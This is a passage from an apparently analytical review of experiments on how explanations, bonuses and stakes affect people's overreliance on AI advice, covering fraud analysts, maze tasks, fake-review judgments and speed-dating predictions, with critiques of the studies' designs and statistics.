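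Fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The researchers assumed that a senior analyst always reaches the right answer but needs ten minutes, and they added that time to each escalated order. This adds about 35 seconds to the average when 5.9% of orders are escalated, and 13 seconds when 2.2% are. The analysts' own time would therefore have fallen only from about 44 seconds to 38. The saving is still real for the retailer if the ten-minute estimate is right.

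Explanations offset some of the gain. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by about 14 (p = 0.03). LIME slowed them by 6 seconds, which could be chance. None of the three significantly improved regret, accuracy or any other measure of correct decisions. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

The analysts nevertheless felt surer. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score. The published paper reports a further rise of more than ten points with explanations, but the preprint's breakdown gives 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, an average rise of about eight points. When the explanations were random or irrelevant, confidence fell back to about the level of the score alone, and the analysts rated the information as worse than when they had no explanation. They could evidently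 tell a sensible list from a senseless one, but, as with the food-plate participants, their ratings did not track their performance.

In the table, analysts caught fewer frauds in each of the five arms with explanations (37% on average) than with the score alone (49%), a pattern that gets little attention in the paper. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, and by a rough calculation the gap is just under two standard errors. Explanations may have distracted the analysts from warning signs, but it is equally possible that the analysts grew used to approving orders as the experiment went on, since approvals rose from 72% in the first arm to about 86% in the last two.

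### No effect found, or no effect

The order of the arms is a weakness of both experiments. In the second, all analysts saw the data alone, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Any effect of practice, boredom or growing familiarity therefore cannot be separated from the effect of what the screen showed. For example, analysts were slower with SHAP than with random explanations (p = 0.08), but Amarasinghe and colleagues note that by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists.

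Each arm reviewed different orders, which added more noise. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated the regret the fraud model alone would have produced on each arm's orders. It ranged from 10.2% for the TreeInterpreter orders to 16.4% for the LIME orders, so the LIME orders were probably harder. Analysts had the highest dollar regret with LIME, but they beat the model by 4.8 points on those orders, compared with 4.1 with the score alone and about 1 or less with the other two methods. The uncertainty is too wide to conclude that LIME was the worst method by dollar regret or the best by improvement over the model.

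The results are also too imprecise to conclude that explanations make no difference. Martin and colleagues give 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with SHAP doing anything from lowering regret by 2.4 percentage points to raising it by 3.4. With regret at around 9%, a 2.4-point reduction would cut it by about a quarter, which a retailer would welcome. The researchers reported how likely their experiment was to detect the differences they found in decision time (almost 70% for explanations against the score), but gave no such figure for regret.

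Showing that there is no effect requires a further step. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) decided in advance which effects were too small to matter, and required at least 95% of the probability to fall within that range. In one test, written explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy, but only 34.8% of the probability fell within the range, so the result did not establish that the explanations were useless. The judges were language models, not people, but the method also applies to studies of people. Using it in the fraud study would first require the retailer to say how small a change in regret it could ignore.

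Martin and colleagues also trained a program to spot fraud using the same information the analysts saw. Explanations did not improve its performance beyond the margin of error. This is consistent with the lists adding little to the data and the score, though with only 500 test orders per arm, this test also had limited precision.

A later experiment from Feedzai avoids the fixed order. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a set of real card payments and four public datasets on subjects such as credit and maternal health. Participants saw one of eight variants of SHAP or no explanation, in random order. No variant reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Both results support the second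 fraud study. However, the accuracy estimates are also consistent with a modest effect in either direction, and the researchers went back to a yes-or-no decision and to counting every mistake equally.

### Why the two experiments disagreed

The switch to dollar regret cannot explain the disagreement by itself, because the two experiments also found opposite effects on accuracy. Seeing the score lowered analysts' accuracy from 62% to 51% in the first experiment and raised it from 77% to 82% in the second. The difference in base rates isn't enough to explain the disagreement either. When the first experiment's results are adjusted to a 15% fraud rate, analysts are still 5 points less accurate with the score than with the data alone.

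The remaining explanations are changes in how the analysts behaved, and chance. A more familiar share of frauds may have helped them use the score sensibly. They could also escalate the most doubtful orders, and they did so most often when they had no score. They may also have learned from taking part in the first experiment. Finally, the evidence that the score did harm in that experiment comes from about 400 orders, with a p-value of 0.08, so there may have been no real harm.

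Amarasinghe and colleagues present the divergence as evidence that small design choices can change a study's conclusions. The comparison does show that conclusions from one design may not hold in another, but because so much changed at once, it cannot show which choice was responsible. Separating the causes would take an experiment that independently varied, for example, the share of frauds and the option to escalate. That would have been hard with three analysts who could spare only a few hours a week. But they were all the analysts available for the retailer's system, so the sample, though small, was representative of that workplace.

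### Real analysts, past orders

Both experiments were application-grounded, but they used past orders, from the autumn of 2019. Declining a good order therefore did not turn a customer away, and approving a fraudulent one did not cost the retailer money.

Neither paper describes a reward or penalty that depended on how well the analysts did. Dollar regret measures what the retailer would have lost if the decisions had been live. The researchers settled its weights partly by talking to the analysts after the experiment, so the analysts could not have been working towards that exact score.

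In interviews reported in the preprint, the analysts said they had tried to review the orders as they would for a client. One found the experiment much less stressful than live work because there were far fewer orders to review in the time available. The analysts also missed the guidance they usually get from managers, who frequently tell them what to aim for. These goals change with the client and the season. Around Black Friday, for instance, the expected review speed can differ from the rest of the year. In normal work the analysts also receive regular feedback on their overall results and on particular orders they got wrong. The experiment gave them no feedback, so they could not find out when to trust an explanation.

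The three analysts used the explanations differently. One would look at them more carefully only if they kept agreeing with experience. Another stopped using them when they did not make sense, which made the work faster. The third read them closely, checked them against the data, and expected to speed up after coming to trust them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that some of this checking would not have happened in live work, which may explain part of the delay they measured. This doubt matters because the slowdown is their clearest evidence against explanations.

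Analysts reviewing live orders might skip the explanations when the queue is long, or read them more closely because they would have to answer for a missed fraud. Neither experiment put them under either pressure.

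## Mazes for one cent or fifty: when a bonus reduces overreliance

Neither fraud experiment can show whether paying the analysts for accuracy would have changed how they used the explanations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) varied both the reward for a right answer and the effort needed to check an answer. In five studies, 731 crowd workers from Prolific looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was generally right 80% of the time.

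Many researchers attribute overreliance to habits of thought: an explanation makes an AI look competent, or people fix on its answer and stop thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people choose, often without noticing, between two strategies. They can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort but leaves them wrong whenever the AI is, or they can solve the task themselves or check the AI's answer, which takes more effort but produces more right answers. People choose the second strategy when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort. That gain rises with the reward for a right answer and with the chance that the AI is wrong. The effort rises with the difficulty of the task and falls if an explanation makes the answer easier to check.

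On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it saves a good deal of effort, and Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the explanations in earlier studies rarely did. Adding up the calories of the ingredients an AI has listed takes about as much work as estimating the calories of the whole meal. Reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as long as reading the passage. When the task is easy, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, there is little effort to save. A study that finds no benefit may therefore have tested an explanation that took too much effort to check, and an easier one might have helped.

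The fraud analysts' results partly fit this idea, since two of the three explanation methods slowed them down and none improved their decisions. But an analyst who checked all six listed features would still not have known whether the order was fraudulent, so effort may not have been the only obstacle.

### Harder mazes and easier explanations

Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to say which one the path from the start led to. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The explanation was a highlighted line from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the line ran through a wall. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong exits that participants accepted. Participants first practised alone and then with the AI, learning each time whether they had been right. They then worked without feedback. The pay was a flat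 $4 for about 20 minutes.

In Study 1, with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit in medium mazes too. The estimated effect for medium mazes fell between those for easy and hard mazes but was imprecise, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

Study 2 replaced the highlighted line with written directions ("left, up, right") that participants had to trace through the maze themselves. In both medium and hard mazes, these participants overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted line, and did no better than people with no explanation. Study 3 made the AI's mistakes more obvious in hard mazes. In one version the line stopped at the wall, and in the other it crossed the wall and turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong exit.

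Studies 2 and 3 compared newly recruited people with participants from the earlier studies, so people were not randomly assigned to the groups being compared. The blue line is also a peculiar explanation, because a program that draws it must already detect where the AI broke the rules of the maze and could therefore reject the answer without asking a person.

These studies also leave it unclear why people accepted wrong answers in hard mazes. Some may have decided that checking was not worth the effort, while others may have tried to check and got lost. Only the first group made the kind of choice the account describes. A bonus helps to tell the two groups apart because it makes people want the right answer more without making the maze easier.

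### One cent or fifty

Study 4 used only hard mazes. Of its 114 participants, 57 saw only the AI's suggested exit and 57 also saw the highlighted path. Everyone completed two blocks of mazes, in random order, one paying $0.01 per correct answer and the other $0.50. The earlier hard-maze studies had 15 test mazes, with the AI wrong on three. Vasconcelos and colleagues added one more maze on which the AI was wrong, so that each block had eight. A perfect block therefore earned 8 cents at the low rate and $4 at the high rate, the latter equal to the base payment for the whole study.

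Both the higher bonus and the explanation lowered overreliance:

| Change | Estimated reduction | 95% interval | Odds of accepting a wrong exit divided by | Example: 50% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $0.01 to $0.50 per correct maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) | 28% |
| From no explanation to a highlighted path | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 | 12 (5.6 to 29) | 8% |

Vasconcelos and colleagues do not name the units of their estimates, but the estimates are almost certainly log-odds. In Study 3, which they analysed in the same way, one interval runs up to 154, and a difference in percentage points cannot exceed 100. The odds of accepting a wrong exit are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The last two columns convert the estimates on this assumption. The final column applies them to an imaginary person who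 would otherwise accept half of the wrong exits.

The explanation's effect was about 2.7 times the bonus's on the log-odds scale, and the two intervals do not overlap. That ranking holds only for these two changes. The highlighted path was close to an ideal explanation, and written directions would probably have reduced overreliance less than the bonus did, since they did not help in Study 2. The hypotheses for Study 4 also concerned only overreliance, but people who work harder for a bonus might also reject some correct advice, or turn down a wrong exit and then choose another wrong one, which earns them nothing.

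### Whether a bonus changes what explanations are worth

Readers of a study with flat pay also need to know whether explanations help more or less when participants earn a bonus for accuracy. Study 4 could have tested this because it combined each bonus with each kind of advice. But Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the bonus and the explanation in separate models, and the test requires a single model that includes both and their interaction.

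The cost-benefit account allows either answer. If participants expect the AI to be wrong on one maze in five, as it was in training, checking earns them a fifth of the bonus on average, or 10 cents at the high rate and 0.2 cents at the low rate. Suppose checking a hard maze feels like 20 cents' worth of effort without the highlighted path and 3 cents' worth with it. Then nobody checks at the low rate, and only people with the path check at the high rate. The explanation therefore helps only when the bonus is high, and a study that paid little for accuracy would miss its value.

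Now suppose the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 8 cents without the path and 0.1 cents with it. People with the path check for either bonus, while people without it check only for the high one. The explanation helps only when the bonus is low, so a study that paid little would exaggerate its value.

Comparing across studies does not help much. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in hard mazes by 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) under flat pay in Study 1 and by 2.47 with bonuses in Study 4. By a rough calculation, the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

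The flat-pay result also shows that participants had reasons other than money to check. In Study 1 a right answer earned nothing extra, yet the explanation still reduced overreliance in hard mazes. People may have wanted to be right, or worried that careless work would be rejected, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that some participants enjoyed the mazes. Their account allows for such motives, but they did not vary or measure them. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Vasconcelos concedes that bonuses might not work in the real world and calls them a useful proxy for other benefits, such as satisfaction in the work. None of the five studies tested whether bonuses are a good proxy for those benefits.

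### Putting a price on an explanation

Study 5 measured how much pay 76 people would give up to have an explanation. The method comes from psychology, where researchers use it to gauge how much people dislike mental effort. A participant could do a maze with the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits, or with the suggestion and an explanation for 50. Choosing the explanation lowered the next offer for that option, and refusing it raised the offer. After five choices, the gap between 100 credits and the latest offer was the value the participant placed on the explanation. An offer that ended at 60, for example, meant a value of 40 credits, or 4 cents in a medium maze.

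Half of the participants compared highlighted paths in easy and medium mazes. They gave up about 17 more credits (5 to 29) for the path in medium mazes than in easy ones. The other half compared highlighted paths with written directions in medium mazes and gave up about 19 more credits (10 to 28) for the paths. Both results fit the account, since participants gave up more credits for the explanations that saved more effort.

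People were willing to pay for highlighted paths in medium mazes, even though Study 1 found that the paths did not clearly reduce overreliance there. They may have wanted to finish faster, or to have the comfort of seeing a complete route, so their willingness to pay does not show that they used the explanations to catch mistakes.

The published formula for adjusting the offers also has a problem. A participant who accepted the explanation at 50 credits and again at 25 would next see an offer of 37.5, when it should have fallen below 25. This may be a misprint, but if the software followed the formula, the study could not have recorded a value above about 67 credits, however much a participant valued the explanation.

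### Two bonuses, one person

Vasconcelos and colleagues had each participant work for both bonuses because people judge a sum against a reference point. This design makes the contrast easy to detect but may also exaggerate it. Someone who has just earned 50 cents a maze may find one cent insulting and stop trying, whereas someone who has only seen the one-cent rate may work normally. Study 4 had no group on flat pay, so part of the measured effect could come from people taking less care at one cent rather than more care at fifty. In most studies and most jobs, people work under one pay scheme at a time. A cleaner test would assign each person to one rate and include a third group with no bonus.

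In pilot studies, the results also changed when the researchers added a progress bar, gave the AI a name or told participants how accurate it was. They chose the most neutral version of each, but results that depend on such details may not transfer easily to a hospital or a bank.

Before the mazes, the team had preregistered two studies of a more ordinary task. People answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text for some groups. The team saw no large effect, stopped well short of the planned number of participants and did not report the results. They attribute the lack of a large effect to five paragraphs being easy to skim. In the long-passage groups without highlights, at least 7 of 17 people in one study and 17 of 57 in the other said that they had skimmed, scanned or searched.

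That account may well be right, but it was offered after the fact. If researchers decide a task was too easy only after it fails to show the effect, no result can count against the account. They could avoid this by first measuring how long people take to check an answer with and without the AI's explanation, then using those times to predict where the explanation will help.

### When effort cannot settle the answer

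A highlighted path through a maze is an unusual explanation because it contains everything needed to check the answer. If the line crosses a wall, the exit is wrong. Most explanations of predictions only indicate what influenced the model. A list from SHAP may show that a billing address raised an order's risk score, but not whether the order is fraudulent. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises Fok and Weld's argument that explanations seldom make people and AI better together than either is alone, because they do not help people verify that an answer is correct.

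*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of this more common kind and found almost the opposite of the maze result. Its 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. An AI gave an answer, and half the participants also saw the words that LIME marked as most important. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. The score was 0 if everyone gave the same answer and 1 if the answers split evenly among the five professions.

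On easy biographies, people who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI's mistakes less often than people who did not. The advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people who saw the highlights agreed with mistakes slightly more often (p = 0.039 for the change across difficulty). Accuracy followed the same pattern, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

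A large maze takes longer to solve, but a patient person will find its one right answer. A biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon stays ambiguous however long someone studies it, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to a medical image that allows more than one diagnosis. A line drawn through a maze therefore saves effort, while a highlighted word in a biography does little for a reader who has no firm view of the answer to compare it with. Participants in the biography study earned £0.01 for each correct answer, about the same as the low rate in Study 4. A larger bonus might have made them read more carefully, but an ambiguous biography would still have lacked the evidence to settle the answer.

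### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No later study appears to have repeated the maze experiment with new participants. In *WebXAII*, Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the screens of Study 1 to demonstrate their software for running user studies. They generated a few new mazes because they did not have the originals, and they recruited no one to solve them.

The most direct later test of the bonus is a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which a fact-checking AI was unsure of its verdict and right only 60.5% of the time. Some workers had no help, some saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, and some also saw its reasoning and verdict. The researchers ran each version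 with and without a bonus equal to the worker's hourly pay, for those who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

Workers without help were more accurate with the bonus on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%, p = 0.049), which fits the idea that pay increases effort. But the bonus did not reduce overreliance, which Jain and colleagues measured as the loss of accuracy on those sentences compared with workers who had no help. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided ones, even with the bonus.

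This experiment also gives weak evidence about whether pay changes how much help improves accuracy. The search results and quotations raised accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3% without a bonus, and from 68.9% to 72.4% with one. The second gain was not statistically significant, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the benefit of assistance. But the gains differ by only 2.5 points, and the groups that had both help and a bonus worked a week after the others.

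The result does not refute Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding, because the bonus worked differently. Every correct answer in the mazes earned money, but in the fact-checking study a worker who expected to finish below 80% had no financial reason to try harder, and unaided workers averaged well below that on these sentences. Checking the AI's reasoning was also harder than spotting a line through a maze wall, since a worker who doubted it had to read the sources.

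Other recent studies have varied the explanation but not the pay. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% of the questions right, and people who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5%. The cost-benefit account predicts this result for a hard task with a readable explanation. Even with these explanations, people recovered from fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

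*AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and crowd workers AI suggestions on tutoring decisions and found that highlighted text had no notable effect on overreliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had departed from the model's answer when it came without an explanation, and one said that the absence made the answer "too hard to trust". These people seem to have taken the explanation as a sign of quality rather than something to check, as the older view of overreliance would suggest.

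*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) extends the cost-benefit idea by paying people to decide independently. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) combined a larger bonus with a more frightening disease and found that overreliance increased.

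## Two experiments that raised the stakes and disagreed

Johnson's result contradicts the first version of a paper by Haduong and Smith (2024), whose title also began *Raising the Stakes*. They reported that people use AI advice more appropriately when a mistake costs them more. They later ran a larger experiment, dropped that conclusion, and rewrote the paper around the new results as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. With more money at risk, the new participants took longer to answer but did not use the AI better, which is closer to Johnson's result.

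### Ten cents or eighty for a mistake

In the first version, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged, with AI advice, whether reviews were genuine or fake. Haduong and Smith promised a bonus and deducted $0.80 from it for each wrong answer in the high-stakes group and $0.10 in the low-stakes group. Eighty-five people got the advice without explanations. Another 76, in a second experiment, also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted most towards the AI's answer.

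The researchers measured reliance with two ratios based on the stricter count, which takes a person's first answer into account. The first is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's answer when it was right. The second is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong, so a higher value means less overreliance.

The larger loss did not change accuracy, which stayed at 48% to 49% with and without explanations. It raised the second ratio by 2 percentage points without explanations and by 3 with them. Neither rise was statistically significant by itself, but the pooled rise of 3 points was (p < 0.05). The first ratio did not change significantly. One comparison of reliance on the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the effect was too small to have much practical meaning (r = 0.023, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect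 one).

The ratios are also puzzling. In the low-stakes group without explanations, the second ratio was about 7%. Taken literally, people gave up 93% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, yet switched in only 9% of the cases where switching would have corrected them. People who could barely tell good advice from bad would have switched at similar rates in both cases. The figures may instead be shares of all the reviews, in which case people facing the larger loss avoided about one more piece of bad advice in every 33 reviews.

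Explanations made no detectable difference to either ratio. This supports the first version's claim that the benefit of higher stakes did not depend on explanations, but only weakly, because the benefit was so small.

### Losses, gains and what the experiments compared

Loss framing means describing a payment as something a person already has and may lose. In a ten-question task, researchers can offer $0.50 for each right answer, or give participants $5 at the start and take back $0.50 for each wrong one. Someone who gets seven right ends up with $3.50 either way. But many people mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining the same amount, which is called loss aversion, so they may try harder under the second description. Haduong and Smith cite earlier research in which such wording put more pressure on people than the promise of a gain. Loss framing is therefore a cheap way for researchers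 with small budgets to raise the stakes of a task.

However, neither version of their paper tests the effect of wording alone. In the first, both groups could lose money, so the experiment compared a small loss with a large one. In the second, participants faced a possible loss in addition to the ordinary bonus, which changed what they could earn. A test of loss framing would have to keep the final payments identical and change only how they are described.

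The researchers expected people who avoid risk to be more careful with the advice. They measured risk aversion with a personality questionnaire, which classed 65% of the participants as risk-loving, and with choices between gambles, which classed 70% as risk-averse. Participants who scored as more risk-averse on either measure were less likely to take correct advice, but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

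### The larger experiment

For the new experiment, Haduong and Smith analysed answers from 302 people on Prolific, each of whom judged 24 hotel reviews. People normally judge about 55% of such reviews correctly without help. The AI was a real classifier with 86% accuracy on a test set, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate it was.

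Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three pay rules, in random order. The baseline paid $0.50 for a right answer, the second also deducted $0.80 for a wrong one, and the third paid the $0.50 only for a right answer given within 30 seconds. About a third of the participants saw no explanations, a third saw LIME highlights, and a third saw a short justification of the AI's label written by ChatGPT, which could have justified the opposite label just as readily.

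The second rule was harsh for a task this difficult. Random guessing would earn an average of 25 cents a review under the baseline but lose 15 cents under the second rule. Breaking even required about 62% accuracy, more than most people could expect to reach. A cautious participant had a strong reason to try harder, but more effort could not make up for evidence missing from the reviews.

People tried harder when they had money to lose, spending 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The share of right answers they kept despite wrong advice fell by 6% without explanations and by 8% with ChatGPT's explanations, and stayed the same with LIME. These declines are uncertain because the AI was wrong on only four reviews per person under each rule, and people had first answered perhaps two of those correctly. By a rough calculation,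 even a fall of 8 percentage points would be less than two standard errors. There is no sign that the potential loss reduced overreliance, but there is also not enough evidence to conclude that it increased overreliance.

The time limit hurt people's decisions more than the loss did. People had 30 seconds, about as long as they normally took, but answered in about 20. With ChatGPT's explanations, they became significantly worse both at taking good advice and at rejecting bad advice (p < 0.01 for each, uncorrected for the number of tests). One participant admitted to just going with the AI's answer in the timed cases. Haduong and Smith also fitted a statistical model to all the data, which linked pressure to lower accuracy. The model doesn't separate the loss from the time limit, so the time limit may account for much of that link.

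The value of an explanation depended on the pay rule. Under the baseline, ChatGPT's explanations improved both ratios, but the loss and the time limit each cancelled that benefit. LIME's highlights made people less likely to take good advice under the baseline, and the loss brought them back to about the level of people without explanations. Testing the two methods only under the baseline would therefore overstate the advantage of ChatGPT's explanations. The researchers suspect that the loss made people more sceptical of generic sentences, such as one faulting a review for praising a hotel too much, but they did not test this.

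Across the three pay rules, accuracy was still higher with ChatGPT's explanations than with LIME's or with no explanation (p < 0.001). If the explanations had merely persuaded people to follow the AI, accuracy would have moved towards 50%, because half of the advice was wrong. People may have found the arguments for true labels more convincing than those for false ones, even though the same language model wrote both.

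### Johnson's invented creatures

Johnson recruited 52 people on Prolific to diagnose illnesses in invented creatures with help from an AI. The low-stakes group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the illness was mild, while the high-stakes group could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The high-stakes group deliberated longer and overrelied more on the AI (r = 0.27). Nobody saw an explanation, so the study did not test how explanations would have affected the extra overreliance.

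The effect is more than ten times the size of the one in Haduong and Smith's first version, but it comes from only 52 participants. If r is an ordinary correlation, its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.5. By a similarly rough calculation, a study with two groups of 26 would detect a true effect of this size only about half the time. Small studies that detect an effect tend to overestimate its size.

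Johnson also included a manipulation check, which asked participants to rate how important the task felt, to test whether the higher stakes made it feel more important. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). The simplest interpretation is that the larger bonus and deadlier disease did not have this effect. If so, chance or something else about the high-stakes instructions must explain the overreliance.

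The check may also have missed a real difference. With groups this small, a p-value of 0.69 is compatible with one group rating the task about two-thirds of a standard deviation more important than the other. Each person also saw only one version, so a participant offered £1.50 did not know that others could earn £4.50, and may have called the task important because it was paid work. The longer deliberation suggests that the instructions changed something, but that could have been worry or interest rather than importance. Asking people after the task how much they stood to earn, and how much a wrong diagnosis had bothered them, would distinguish those who missed the instructions from those who read them and did not care.

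Most other studies of stakes lack even this much. Apart from longer answering times, Haduong and Smith's best evidence that people felt the loss is that two participants wrote that they were determined to avoid losing some of their bonus.

### Paying the full bonus to everyone

Johnson told participants that their bonus depended on their accuracy, but then paid everyone the full amount. This meant that people who struggled with an unfamiliar task did not earn less, but participants had agreed to work under a rule that did not apply. Researchers who mislead people like this normally tell them the truth afterwards, so that they can object or withdraw their data.

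The deception does not by itself invalidate the result, because a participant who believed the promise had the same incentive as one whose pay really depended on accuracy. But some participants may not have believed it. Experienced crowd workers take part in many studies, and anyone who has received a full bonus after performing poorly has reason to doubt the next promise. Experimental economists generally forbid deception about payment because it can weaken the incentives in other people's studies in this way. Doubt would also probably shrink the gap between the £1.50 and £4.50 groups.

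When participants really lose money for their mistakes, some can end up badly paid. Haduong and Smith guaranteed their Prolific participants $20 an hour and topped up anyone who fell short. The session took about half an hour and the base pay was $6, so anyone whose bonuses came to less than $4 received $10 regardless, and another mistake would not have reduced their pay. Average pay was $33 an hour, so the guarantee probably affected a minority, but those were the people who had made the most mistakes.

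### Why the answers might differ

Johnson's bonus depended on reaching a threshold of total accuracy, whereas Haduong and Smith charged for each wrong answer. The two rules can favour different behaviour. Suppose a test of ten cases pays a bonus only to people who get at least eight right, and the AI is known to be right on exactly eight. Someone who accepts all its advice is certain of the bonus. Someone who ignores it and has a 75% chance of getting each case right has only a 53% chance of the bonus. The larger the bonus, the more people in this position gain by accepting everything, including two wrong answers that count as overreliance. With a fee for each mistake, the choice makes little difference, because following the AI gives eight right answers and working alone gives 7.5 on average.

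Participants do not usually know an AI's accuracy so exactly, but they may believe it is more accurate than they are. Higher stakes would then lead them to rely on it more. That would be a sensible response to the pay rule, even though a researcher would record it as a failure of judgment.

The two tasks also gave people different ways to check the AI. Fake reviews offer few reliable clues. Some participants looked for typing errors, some looked for specific details, and several admitted to guessing. With an invented creature, a participant who doubts the AI can rely only on what the study's instructions taught. In the mazes, where people could work out the answer with extra effort, a higher bonus did reduce overreliance.

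Different ways of counting overreliance can widen the gap further. Unlike the simple count, Haduong and Smith's ratio leaves out cases that a person got wrong at first. A task about unfamiliar creatures is likely to produce many such cases, so two studies could report different effects of stakes even if people changed their minds equally often.

Sample size may matter more than any of these differences. The first performance-pressure experiments found an effect close to zero, Johnson's interval reaches almost to zero, and the later experiment has few informative answers per person. These results may all be imprecise estimates of a small effect, in which case there is no disagreement to explain.

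### Two thousand people predicting speed dates

A much larger experiment found no effect of stakes on how far people follow a model. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether each of 40 people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Participants read about the pair, made a prediction, saw the model's and could revise their own. The researchers mainly wanted to test whether people trust a model more when told it is accurate. They told some participants that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, of which 80% were right.

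They added the bonus in case critics blamed any lack of effect on participants having nothing to gain. About half of the participants, chosen at random, received a flat $1.50. The others received the same $1.50 plus $0.10 for each correct final prediction, up to $4.

| | Effect of the bonus in the first half | Effect of the stated accuracy in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the model | not significant (p = 0.30) | significant (3.6% of the variation) |
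| Switches to the model's answer after disagreeing | not significant (p = 0.11) | significant (6.1% of the variation) |
| Trust rating, from 1 to 10 | not significant (p = 0.92) | significant (4.9% of the variation) |

Halfway through, participants learned how accurate they and the model had been. The bonus had no significant effect after that either. The researchers had added the bonus to test whether it would change the influence of the stated accuracy, and it did not.

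With about a thousand people on each pay scheme, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, so a bonus of this size probably had little effect on agreement. However, agreement counts accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice the same way, so it doesn't measure overreliance. The model made 16 right predictions and 4 wrong ones in each half. If the bonus had led a person to accept one more right prediction and reject one more wrong one, agreement would have stayed the same while accuracy rose by two answers out of 20.

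Checking the model's predictions about two strangers more carefully would also rarely have earned participants a larger bonus than accepting those predictions. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants were at least as accurate as the model in the first half, and someone who followed it throughout would have earned $3.20 of the possible $4. Yin and colleagues caution that they tested a limited range of stakes, and that the size of the stakes might matter to doctors making life-or-death decisions.

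The experiments side by side:

| | People | What changed | Explanations | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haduong and Smith, first version | 161 | $0.80 or $0.10 lost per error | none or LIME | slightly less overreliance, same accuracy |
| Haduong and Smith, later version | 302 | $0.50 per right answer, with or without $0.80 lost per error | none, LIME or ChatGPT | more time, no clear gain in reliance or accuracy |
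| Johnson | 52 | £4.50 or £1.50 bonus, with a deadly or mild illness | none | more time, more overreliance |
| Yin and colleagues | 1,994 | $0.10 per right answer or flat pay | none | no significant change in agreement or trust |

A more recent experiment, the second study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), also varied both the stakes and whether people received AI advice. It measured how often people withheld judgment instead of answering. The influence of the advice did not differ significantly between low and high stakes (p = 0.312). The share of correct answers was higher under high stakes than under low stakes, by about 6 points without advice and 7 points with it, so higher stakes seem to have helped about equally in both cases. The study did not vary explanations.

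### What a story about danger can stand in for

Johnson changed the bonus and the illness together, so the study cannot show whether people responded to the extra £3 or to the word "life-threatening". Separating the two effects would take four groups, one for each combination of bonus and illness. Reliably detecting an effect the size of Johnson's takes about 50 people per group, roughly twice as many as Johnson had.

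A story can change how people approach a task even when nothing depends on the answer. Someone who reads that a disease is deadly may look longer at the symptoms, or treat a missed case as worse than a false alarm. Researchers can use stories to study whether the wording of a case affects attention or caution without putting anyone at risk. A story also costs nothing, unlike a bonus large enough to matter to everyone.

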